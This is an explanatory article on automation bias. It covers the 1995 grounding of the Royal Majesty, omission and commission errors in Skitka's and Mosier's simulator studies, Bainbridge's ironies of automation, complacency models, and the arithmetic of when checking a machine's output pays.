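# Automation bias: uncritical trust in automated systems and the loss of human control

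## What is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on the output of an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. People with this bias overlook what the system fails to detect and follow its output when it is wrong. Psychologists first described it among pilots in the 1990s, and researchers have since reported it in medicine and the armed forces. It usually involves an automated decision aid, a system that monitors a situation and gives alerts, advice or proposed actions to a person who can still decide otherwise. Examples include spell-checkers and software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays.

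### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought it was about 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes. No one was injured, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

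About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver had come loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, an estimate of position from speed and compass heading that does not account for wind or current. It chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat. The autopilot was not programmed to recognise the change, and it steered by the estimate for more than 34 hours while wind and sea pushed the ship sideways. An alarm for bad position data compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Without the satellite signal, both positions were calculated from the same speed and heading, so they matched and the alarm did not sound.

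The officers had other evidence of the ship's position. Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system, gave the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston lanes. He could not identify it by eye in the glare of the sunset and assumed it was the buoy, but the target was probably a different buoy marking a wreck. The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported high red lights to port and later blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The NTSB concluded that the officers were "for all intents and purposes, sailing the map display". It attributed the grounding to their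 over-reliance on the automation and the second officer's failure to act, but also to poor training by the shipping company and to faults in the design of the bridge system and its procedures.

### Omission and commission errors

The term "automation bias" comes from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who observed the behaviour in pilots flying a simulator. In 1998 they defined it as the errors that result from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. A pilot has an altimeter, engine gauges, a flight plan and a computer that combines information from all of them, and the shortcut is to attend only to the computer. Mosier's collaborator Linda Skitka pointed out in *Automation*, a report to NASA on their research, that automated aids are generally accurate, but that relying on them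 indiscriminately causes errors, just as careless use of any other rule of thumb does.

Skitka divided the errors into two types. An omission error happens when people fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. A commission error happens when people follow the aid's instruction or warning without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information.

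Suppose someone writing a letter types "form" instead of "from". The spell-checker doesn't flag it, since both are English words. The writer sees no red line and sends the letter without rereading it, which is an omission error. In the next letter, the spell-checker underlines a client's unusual but correctly spelled surname and suggests a common word. The writer makes a commission error by accepting the suggestion, even though the client's business card is on the desk.

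The business card matters because Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that a mistake counts as automation bias only if evidence against the machine was within reach. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction while the flight instruments disagree with it may be showing the bias. If nothing in the cockpit contradicts the instruction, the pilot just has faulty equipment. They would also exclude an operator whose workload leaves no reasonable chance to check. The Royal Majesty is a clear case by this test, and its officers made both kinds of error. No alarm sounded, so nobody looked for a fault. The map display showed the ship in the traffic lanes, so the chief officer saw no need to confirm the buoy.

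### Bias as a shortcut and bias as trust

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, used the term differently in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) while explaining how crews of the Patriot air-defence missile system came to shoot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. He defined automation bias as "unwarranted over-reliance on automation". It appears as monitoring failures and skewed decisions, which usually involve "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". In essence, he wrote, control responsibility is "ceded to the machine".

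Mosier and Skitka define automation bias by how a person handles information, including which sources they consult and how far they compare them. Hawley defines it as an attitude of unearned trust in the machine, which leaves the machine in control. Policy writing is closer to Hawley's definition. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines the bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system.

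The shortcut and the attitude can occur separately. A tired operator may skip a check without having much faith in the system, while another may check, find contrary evidence and still follow the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias weak when people never consult the contrary evidence and strong when they are aware of it but follow the machine anyway. They liken the weak form to negligence, while in the strong form the person defers to the machine as the higher authority. The second officer of the Royal Majesty, who heard what the lookouts saw and carried on, comes close to the strong form.

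Some evidence counts against making trust part of the definition. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) drew on their study of specialists who read breast X-rays with computer prompts. The prompts made some decisions worse, and could do so even when the specialists said they mistrusted the tool. Trust may still be a cause of automation bias, but Mosier and Skitka's definition has a practical advantage because an observer can often see whether a person looked at the other evidence, whereas trust has to be inferred or asked about.

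### Trust, reliance and complacency

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one could lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it, because intentions and circumstances come between the two. Operators who trust a system may have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, some researchers discussed by Alberdi and colleagues argue that busy operators knowingly depend on an imperfect aid because they need their attention for other tasks.

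Safety depends on how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do, which Lee and See call calibration. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See add that a large change in how well the machine performs may produce only a small change in trust. People may also trust the whole system when only some of its functions or modes deserve it. The officers of the Royal Majesty had had three and a half years of good service from the ship's GPS, but the trust they had developed was appropriate only when the receiver had a satellite signal, not when it was in dead-reckoning mode.

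Researchers still describe the ways reliance goes wrong using terms that Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley set out in 1997. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give the example of paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. In a single decision, over-reliance means accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output.

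False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the danger is. If a fault is present in one check in a thousand, and an alarm always catches it but also goes off in one per cent of normal checks, a thousand checks will produce about eleven alarms, ten of them false. The alarm is very accurate by most standards, but an operator may understandably learn to ignore it.

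They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on the people who remain, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of the automation. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

Automation complacency, a narrower idea than misuse, means monitoring an automated system too little because one assumes that it is working. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) treats complacency and automation bias as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that the word "complacency" blames operators for problems that often lie in the machine. Alberdi and colleagues share this concern, because a designer who blames complacency will prescribe training and look no further. The Royal Majesty case supports both sides.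 All the watch officers knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant, and they read coordinates off the screen that displayed those letters. But the receiver's one-second chirp, in another part of the bridge, was a poor alarm, and the installer had left its connection for a loud external alarm unused.

### Forms of human control

How much damage automation bias can do depends on how a system divides work between person and machine. Under manual control, a person makes each decision and carries it out, perhaps with the help of instruments. In semi-automatic mode, the machine prepares an action but needs a person's authorisation to carry it out. In automatic mode, the system acts unless a person stops it. Under supervisory, or on-the-loop, control, the machine runs the process while a person monitors it and intervenes when needed. The Royal Majesty sailed under supervisory control from Bermuda until a few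 minutes before it ran aground, when the second officer switched off the autopilot and took the helm.

In semi-automatic mode, a wrong proposal does harm only if the operator approves it, whereas in automatic mode it does harm unless the operator intervenes. Automation also varies in degree within a single system, since a machine may gather information, analyse it, choose an action or execute it, and may do each partly or completely. According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, full automation often suits rigid tasks with little chance of failure, but higher levels of automation are inadvisable where conditions keep changing and no aid can be perfectly reliable.

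A human decision counts as control only if the person also understands what is going on. This understanding, usually called situation awareness, consists of knowing the present state of things, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Hawley calls it the key to effective control and warns that it takes far more than icons on a screen. The officers of the Royal Majesty had a detailed and convincing but false picture of their position.

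### Bainbridge's ironies

Automation can weaken this understanding. Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mainly about industrial plants, with examples from aircraft. She wrote that designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but they leave him the tasks they cannot think how to automate. In practice, he has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

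Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. A traditional remedy is to make the operator keep a log, but Bainbridge objected that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". In 1995, the master of the Royal Majesty required his officers to plot the ship's position by hand every hour. They used coordinates from the faulty GPS, so their plots matched the map display.

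Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and corrects, and may make the process oscillate. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people readily recall only what they use often. Operators also need a current sense of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get it. Someone who must step in suddenly doesn't have that time. The second officer of the Royal Majesty took the helm about five minutes before the grounding, when the ship veered without warning, and he did not know why it had veered.

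Bainbridge's point about fading skill explains less of that accident than her point about monitoring, since the officers were well able to compare two receivers or look up a flashing light on a chart. She expected the loss of skill to matter more later. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and the plants relied on experience that these operators' successors would not have.

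A machine fails when something unusual is wrong, so the person who takes over arguably needs to be more skilled than average. This leads to Bainbridge's last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. The maker of the Royal Majesty's autopilot offered classroom and simulator courses, but the NTSB found that the ship's owner had bought none. The second officer, who joined the company on 1 May 1995, stood watch alone after three weeks. He had learned the system by reading the manuals, watching the other officers and using the equipment under their supervision.

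## How was automation bias shown in experiments?

The officers of the Royal Majesty might have missed the buoy even without a GPS display. To find out whether an aid makes people less watchful, researchers have to give the same task to people with and without the aid and compare what they miss. Skitka, Mosier and their colleague Mark Burdick published an experiment of this kind in 1999.

### Students with and without an aid

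Skitka described the experiment in the report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates, who took part for course credit, sat one at a time at a computer that simulated the monitoring and tracking work of flying an airliner. The screen had four parts. In one, the student used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a drifting circle. This task was continuous and needed the most attention. In another, a square representing the aircraft moved across a map, and each time it reached a coloured triangle the student pressed the button of that colour, as if radioing a position to the ground. The third part showed gauges. When one gauge entered a red zone the student pressed its button, and when three did so together the student pressed a reset button. A gauge that got no response returned to normal after ten seconds.

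The fourth part of the screen was for the automated aid. Half the students had the aid, which displayed a message at each event and recommended a response. The other half had only the map and the gauges.

After two five-minute practice runs, each student flew eight trials, which together lasted a little over an hour and contained 100 events. The aid gave no message for six events and a wrong instruction for six others. Skitka therefore describes it as 94% reliable both at announcing events and in its instructions, though it was right on only 88 of the 100 events.

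The experimenter told the students who had the aid that it might miss events or give faulty information, and that the map and gauges were always accurate. In a questionnaire afterwards, all of these students remembered that the gauges were accurate. Three of the 40 wrote that the aid was completely reliable, but they also estimated that it had sometimes failed. A student who saw the aid and a gauge disagree therefore had no good reason to follow the aid.

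Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it did not announce, while students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 (3%). Both groups faced identical events on identical gauges, so the difficulty of the events cannot explain the difference.

The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, while 23.1% followed five and another 23.1% followed all six. These commission errors have no comparison group, because students without an aid had no wrong instructions to follow. A second experiment, which also tested two-person crews, training and on-screen prompts, replicated the result. Students in it who received the ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the aid's six wrong instructions.

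The abstract and discussion of Skitka's NASA report wrongly give students with the aid an accuracy of 65% on the six unannounced events. Those students missed an average of 2.44 of the six, so their accuracy was 59%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press account of the 1999 journal article, gives error rates of about 41% on the unannounced events and 65% on the wrong instructions. So 65% is the share of wrong instructions that students followed, and the NASA report seems to have mistakenly used it as their accuracy on the unannounced events.

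### Gains and losses from the aid

An aid that causes errors may still be worth having. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The table breaks this difference down by what the aid did.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88 events) | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
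| Aid silent (6 events) | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Aid wrong (6 events) | 2.08 | about 6 (inferred) | about −3.9 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

Skitka reports the first and last rows directly. The figures for the silent aid are six minus the average number of misses, and the 2.08 is six minus the 3.92 wrong instructions that students followed. The three figures for students with the aid add up to exactly 88.67, which is further evidence against the 65% accuracy figure.

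The "about 6" is an inference from the totals. Subtracting 71.85 and 5.82 from 83.68 leaves 6.01, slightly more than the maximum for six events, so rounding or missing data must have had a small effect. A nearly perfect score is still plausible, because the gauge readings generally required no action, or a different action from the one the aid recommended, and students without an aid had no message to mislead them.

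The aid therefore added about 11 correct responses and lost about six. The losses came from only 12 events, those on which the aid failed. Students without an aid got nearly all of these right, while students with one got fewer than half. If the aid had failed on about 20 events, with the same mix of silences and wrong instructions, the net gain would have disappeared. This assumes students would have relied on the worse aid just as heavily, though they might well have become more careful.

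The totals also give every event the same weight, so missing a triangle on the map counts as much as missing three gauges in the red. On a real aircraft, shutting down one engine by mistake could matter more than making many radio calls promptly, so an aid that raises average accuracy may not make flying safer.

Oddly, the students without an aid responded correctly to 82% of the 88 ordinary events but missed only 3% of the six critical ones. The scoring probably explains part of this difference. On the critical events, Skitka counted any response, even a wrong one, as a sign that the student had noticed. The 3% therefore measures attention and is a poor guide to how well students did the task. She scored both groups in the same way, so the comparison between them still holds.

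Skitka found no sign that automation freed the operator for other work, which is often used to justify it. Students with the aid kept the aircraft symbol on target no better than students without it, and the two groups rated the task as equally difficult and reported equal effort.

The experiment showed that having an automated aid, rather than no help, made students miss more events. It did not test students who had another person calling out the events, so it does not establish Skitka's conclusion that automation bias is "something unique to automated decision making contexts". A fallible human assistant might have had the same effect, and Skitka herself cites research in which people made more errors on a watching task in groups than alone.

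### What the students believed about the aid

On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81.35% of events and that 81.89% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94% for both. If trust means the reliability a person expects from a machine, these students trusted the aid too little but still followed most of its wrong instructions. This is a clear experimental example of Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance.

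Other beliefs were more closely related to the errors. Students who agreed that the aid helped them respond more accurately made more errors of both kinds. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.59 for commission errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map also made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.66.

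In Skitka's table, students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, which agrees with the other results. For wrong instructions, the estimated percentage of failures correlated at −0.35 with omission errors and −0.44 with commission errors. Skitka contradicts this table when she writes that the students who considered the aid most reliable were the least likely to make errors, and she calls the overall picture somewhat contradictory.

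These correlations cannot show that beliefs caused the errors, because the students answered the questionnaire after the trials. A student who had been checking the gauges would have caught the aid's failures, and so would have made fewer errors and given a higher estimate of the number of failures. Students who knew they had stopped watching the gauges may also have said afterwards that watching them was the aid's job.

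### Choosing between a computer and gauges

A student who followed a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauges, which Skitka calls short-circuited analysis, or may have looked but given them less weight than the computer, which she calls discounting. She could not tell which had happened from button presses alone, so she wrote three scenarios in which nobody had to look for information. Each described a disagreement between a computer and a set of gauges and stated how often each source was correct.

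In the first experiment, 70 students imagined flying a two-engine aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer showed a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning that engine off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, one for each combination of the computer's accuracy (90%, 80% or 50%), the gauges' accuracy (the same three levels) and the distance to the nearest airport (close or far). Skitka scored a choice for the computer as +1 and a choice for the gauges as −1, so a group with no preference would average zero.

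The average score was 0.01. Students were about equally likely to follow either source when both were equally reliable, and otherwise chose the more reliable one in the great majority of cases, however far away the airport was. Many individual students nonetheless favored one source, choosing it about 12 times out of 18 (the most common scores were −0.33 and 0.33). Skitka looked for personality traits that explained these leanings, but none predicted them in all three scenarios.

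Both sources in this scenario indicated that an action was needed. In the simulator, the aid always recommended an action, but the gauges often showed that none was needed. Students there might have followed the aid simply because they preferred to act. Skitka tested this possibility with the other two scenarios.

In one scenario, 69 students imagined driving home at night. For half of them, the car's computer warned that the engine had no oil pressure and recommended stopping, while the gauges were normal. For the rest, the gauges showed a fault and the computer did not. In the other scenario, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear power station where only one of the two sources indicated that the reactor was overheating. An emergency shutdown could cut off electricity to thousands of people for hours.

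Again the students had no general preference for the computer, with averages of −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the power station. But they did prefer to act, and Skitka's scores imply that they chose to shut down the reactor about 68% of the time when the computer indicated that they should and about 69% when the gauges did. The preference for acting was stronger when the scenario included a danger of releasing radioactivity. Drivers leaned towards stopping in a safe neighbourhood but had no clear preference in an unsafe one.

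This weakens the simulator's evidence on commission errors, since some students may have pressed a button because obeying an instruction to act seemed safer than ignoring it. It doesn't weaken the evidence on omission errors, because those consist of doing nothing and a preference for action would have made them rarer. The omission result also has a comparison group, which makes it the stronger of the two.

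Skitka took the scenarios as evidence for short-circuited analysis. She argued that people weigh gauge readings properly when they have them in front of them, so those who follow a wrong instruction in the simulator have probably not looked at the gauges. If so, most of the students' commission errors would be what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias. The inference is reasonable but not secure, because the students in the scenarios only had to compare two percentages and had no circle to track while they did it. The same people might still dismiss a gauge that they glimpsed while busy.

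### Pilots and the false fire warning

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* (1998) that professional pilots make these errors too. The pilots were used to "glass cockpits", where computer screens have replaced most of the dials, and they flew simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors.

In the best-known part of this research, described by Aviation Today, pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays very like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded them that five indicators of an engine fire were available besides the message on the central warning display. The researchers had programmed that display to announce a fire that did not exist. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that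 without further signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots' memories may explain why their actions did not match their answers. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) recalls that pilots justified the shutdown by citing several other indicators that they "remembered" confirming the fire. None of those indicators had been present. Mosier calls this phantom memory, and she and her colleagues found it again in a study published in 2001.

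The pilots may have believed during the flight that they had seen the other signs, in which case they were following their own rule about engine fires but had the facts wrong. Or they may have filled in the memory later, when someone asked them to explain the decision. The published accounts do not show which happened, but in either case a pilot's statement that he checked the other signs is poor evidence that he did.

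Phantom memory also suggests a third possibility besides Skitka's two, not looking and discounting. A pilot may glance at the right instrument and see what the warning has led him to expect. Mosier thinks experience can make this worse, because experienced pilots have stronger expectations about what should be there.

In a 2007 study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who noticed contradictory indications took longer to reach a diagnosis, consulted more information and double-checked more of it. Under time pressure, however, they searched much less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. These results from professional pilots give some support to short-circuited analysis, though the pilots were diagnosing a problem and so had a reason to search.

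Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots more careful by holding some of them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data. Perhaps conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments, in which case telling other pilots that they are accountable would not change much.

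Like the students' wrong instructions, the false fire warning provides no comparison with people working without automation, since a pilot without an automated warning cannot obey a false one. Aviation Today mentions a separate experiment that did compare equipment. In it, 25% of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, against 75% of crews with equipment that sensed the state of the aircraft automatically. This large difference suggests that the automation itself influenced the decision.

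### Steady automation and complacency

Skitka's students had to track a moving circle while watching the gauges, and an earlier experiment suggests this second task was important. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, describe their results as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

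The researchers varied how consistently the routine detected malfunctions. For some participants, its detection rate stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those with the changing one.

When participants only had to watch for malfunctions, they detected the automation's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability changed. They missed failures when they had other work to do and the automation's reliability stayed constant.

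This result qualifies Bainbridge's warning about monitoring but doesn't contradict it, because the sessions lasted about half an hour, the limit she gave for effective attention. Within that time, competing work impaired monitoring more than monotony did. The operators she described and the officers of the Royal Majesty had much longer watches, so both could have affected them.

People may stop watching a machine even if it isn't very good, provided they have grown used to how it behaves. In this experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues compared automation whose performance stayed steady with automation whose performance varied, and some of the people in the steady group had a routine that performed poorly throughout. Similarly, Skitka's students thought their aid failed nearly one time in five and still left much of the watching to it.

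### The limits of students and simulators

Most of these participants were students with only course credit at stake, and Skitka's had about an hour's experience with the aid. But inexperience does not account for the errors. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency and automation bias among experts as well as beginners, and found that simple practice did not eliminate complacency. Still, the rates at which students missed unannounced faults (41%) and followed wrong instructions (65%) in one simulation are no basis for predicting the rates among trained staff.

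The aid also failed far more often than most equipment that people use at work. It failed twelve times in a little over an hour, or roughly once every five and a half minutes, whereas the GPS on the Royal Majesty had worked well for years. People who almost never see a machine fail have less reason to check it, so they might catch an even smaller share of its failures than the students did, but there would also be far fewer failures to catch. An hour-long experiment cannot show how these two effects balance over years of use.

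The laboratory omission errors differed from the one on the ship because the gauges had a ten-second limit. A student who looked at the joystick task for too long could miss an event for good, whereas the officers had more than 34 hours to notice the letters on the GPS receiver. Brief lapses of attention can explain much of what the students missed, but not why officers on successive watches failed to act on a sign that stayed on the screen.

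Skitka's students knew from her instructions that the gauges were always right, so she could clearly define an error. Real instruments can fail, so a pilot whose computer and gauge disagree has to work out which is faulty, and following the computer is sometimes the better choice. Aviation Today notes that a pilot who has not been following events closely may doubt himself before he suspects the equipment. The students had less reason for such doubt, which makes their errors easier to classify but their decisions less like those that operators face.

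Simulated flights may distort the behaviour of professionals in either direction. Shutting down a healthy engine in a simulator endangers nobody, so pilots may do it more readily than they would in the air. They also know that simulator sessions usually include emergencies, so a fire warning there is more likely to be part of the exercise than a fault in the warning system. But the pilots had just heard a reminder about the other signs of fire and knew that researchers were watching them, both of which should have made them more careful than usual.

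## Why do people rely on a machine they know can be wrong, and when is that a mistake?

The students in Skitka's study relied on an aid they knew could be wrong, so ignorance of its faults cannot explain their errors. Psychologists have proposed that people rely on such a machine to save mental effort, because they think it analyzes information better than they do, or because they share responsibility with it as they would with a colleague.

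### Effort, authority and shared responsibility

Checking a machine's answer can mean doing the job again. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on a calculator and then does the same multiplication by hand has gained little from the calculator. People tend to think only as hard as a task seems to require, and a task seems to require little thought when a machine that is usually right has already given an answer.

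An experiment with 120 medical students at Australian universities measured how much less people check when they have an automated aid. Each student prescribed medicines for imaginary patients on a simulated computer system. One medicine in each case was dangerous for that patient, and the system's built-in drug reference had enough information to show why. Some cases had a correct alert about the dangerous medicine, some had no alerts, and some had a faulty alert that missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one. The researchers told the students that alerts could be wrong and that they should believe the reference if the two disagreed. In cases where students opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it when there were no alerts, 27% when alerts were faulty and 18% when alerts were correct, according to *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing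 Errors* (2019).

People probably don't rely on automated aids only to save effort, because Skitka's students reported working just as hard with the aid as without it. But they may have saved effort without noticing, or used the effort they saved on the gauges to read the aid's messages.

People may rely on a machine because they trust its analysis to be superior. Lee and See argue that trust replaces supervision when people cannot directly observe what someone else is doing, and that it guides reliance on automation too complex to understand fully. Skitka's scenarios give this explanation little support, since her students did not generally prefer a computer to equally accurate gauges. But gauges are easy to read, and she had told the students exactly how accurate each source was. People may defer more to a machine when they could not have reached its conclusions themselves and cannot judge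 them.

The third explanation is social loafing, the tendency of people to work less hard in a group than alone. People may treat an automated aid as another member of the group. Lee and See review evidence that people respond to computers partly as they respond to each other. For example, software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, while submissive users preferred "Perhaps you should do this". Skitka's students made more errors if they said that the aid let them off-load responsibility, which fits the explanation. However, Mosier and colleagues failed to make pilots more careful by holding them accountable. Adding a second person may not solve the problem either, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

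### The attentional model

Parasuraman and Manzey combined these influences in a model built around attention. It begins with what they call complacency potential, a person's tendency to be less attentive when working with a particular machine. This depends partly on personal factors, such as attitude to technology and confidence in one's own ability. The tendency is also stronger when the machine is reliable, behaves consistently and does more of the work.

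Whether the tendency to rely on a machine affects behaviour depends on the situation. Someone with nothing else to do may watch the machine anyway, but other tasks or tiredness can draw attention away from it. The person then checks the other instruments less often or without much thought. This does no harm while the machine works properly, but when it fails, the person may follow its wrong advice or miss a fault that it did not report.

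Each time someone skips a check and nothing goes wrong, the check seems less necessary and the next one becomes easier to skip. Parasuraman and Manzey describe this loop as a form of learned carelessness. A failure that the person notices makes them more attentive.

If a reliable machine fails once in 1,000 uses, a person who never checks it will on average have 999 harmless experiences for each failure, and may not find out about the failure. A doctor who withholds a safe drug because of a false alert may never learn that the patient could have taken it. The officers of the Royal Majesty had more than three years of uneventful experience with their GPS, so by this account nothing had taught them to compare it with the Loran-C.

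The loop explains less about Skitka's students. They noticed enough of their aid's failures to underrate it, but they kept relying on it. The model also includes competition for attention, which fits their behaviour better.

People may also look at contrary evidence without taking it in. In the prescribing experiment, 45.9% of students who opened the reference for a medicine with a false alert still obeyed the alert, although the reference contradicted it. With faulty alerts, 46% missed the dangerous medicine despite opening the reference that could have shown them the danger, but 35% did the same with no alerts. Most of these misses therefore probably came from hurried or unskilled reading, and only the difference between the two figures suggests an effect of the alerts.

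Students who obeyed a false alert spent 23.6% of their time on references, compared with 29.7% for those who made no error. Checking is therefore a matter of degree, and a student can open the right page without checking it fully. Researchers could not tell from the computer's log whether a student had understood the page but preferred the alert, or had never taken in the page's content. Jovchevski and colleagues' distinction between strong and weak bias depends on this difference, so it is hard to apply even when a researcher knows which page was on the screen.

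### Workload and the cost of checking

Much of the early research used simulators in which people did several tasks at once, and the usual view was that automation bias occurs only when people multitask. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them from health care, and found the bias in single tasks too. These were typically diagnostic rather than monitoring tasks, in which the machine's answer was complicated to verify. Lyell and Coiera suggested that the common factor is mental load, which can come from one difficult check as well as from many simultaneous tasks. However, the evidence was patchy, and few of the studies reported whether the difference from a control condition was statistically significant.

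The prescribing experiment tested the idea more directly. A simple case had three medicines and three additional facts about the patient, such as an allergy or a test result, while a complex case had eight medicines and nine such facts. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an earlier report on the experiment, found that neither complexity nor interruptions affected the errors due to automation bias. A further analysis found that students who missed the dangerous medicine had a lower mental load than those who caught it.

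This finding is the opposite of what the workload explanation predicts, but it does not refute the explanation. A student who looks up eight medicines and compares them with the patient's history has more to think about than one who waits for an alert, so careful students would have a high load because they checked the medicines. A low load may therefore result from relying on the alerts, even if a high load sometimes causes people to rely on them.

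The times in the experiment suggest that students limited their checking. They took a median of 2 minutes 45 seconds on a simple case and 5 minutes 25 seconds on a complex one, but the share of that time spent on references fell from 33.6% to 19.5%. That is very roughly 55 seconds of reading in a simple case and 63 seconds in a complex one. The complex case had nearly three times as many medicines, so students spent less than half as much reading time on each. If students generally check for about a minute whatever the case requires, the quality of the check will depend on how much they can cover in that time.

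### When reliance is a mistake

None of these causes shows that relying on the machine is wrong. Lee and See advise matching trust to what the machine can do, but someone who correctly believes a machine is right 95% of the time still has to decide whether to check its next answer. That decision depends on what the check is likely to achieve.

Let e be the machine's error rate, d the share of its errors that the person catches, and f the share of its correct outputs that the person wrongly overrules. The error rate of the person and machine together is

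e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the machine's errors that the person accepts, and the second is the correct outputs that the person overrules. The formula assumes a yes-or-no decision, so overruling a wrong output always gives the right answer.

Suppose the machine is wrong in 5% of cases and the person catches 60% of its errors. The errors the person misses leave 2% of all cases wrong. If the person also overrules 2% of the correct outputs, that adds 1.9%, for a total of 3.9%, which is better than the machine alone. If the person overrules 4% of them, the total is 5.8%, which is worse. An increase of two percentage points in the share of correct outputs overruled is enough to make the person's involvement harmful, because correct outputs are so much more common than wrong ones.

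The person reduces the number of errors only if ed is greater than (1 − e)f. The table assumes that the person catches 60% of the machine's errors. The middle column also assumes that the person overrules 2% of its correct outputs, and the last column gives the highest value of f at which the person does not increase the number of errors.

| Machine's error rate | Error rate of person and machine | Highest harmless f |
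|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.6% | 15% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

The same person who halves the errors of a poor machine more than doubles those of a very good one. People may therefore be right to overrule machines less often as the machines improve. Experiments suggest that people often lose some of the available accuracy. In its review of earlier research, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that people working with AI do better on average than people working alone, but often worse than the better of the two, person or AI, would have done alone.

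More vigilance does not always help. Suppose a person working with a machine that is wrong 5% of the time becomes more suspicious, catching 80% of its errors but also overruling 8% of its correct outputs. The combined error rate rises to 8.6%, although a supervisor who looked only at cases where the machine was wrong would see an improvement.

### When checking pays

A check also takes time. Let L be the cost of an error and c the cost of a check. Without checking, the expected cost of a case is eL. With checking, it is the combined error rate times L, plus c. Checking therefore pays when

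[ed − (1 − e)f]L > c

In the example with a total of 3.9%, checking prevents 1.1 errors per 100 cases, or about one error in every 91 cases. If each check takes a minute, preventing one error takes about an hour and a half. That would be a poor use of time to catch a misspelled word in an internal email, but a very good one to catch a dangerous prescription.

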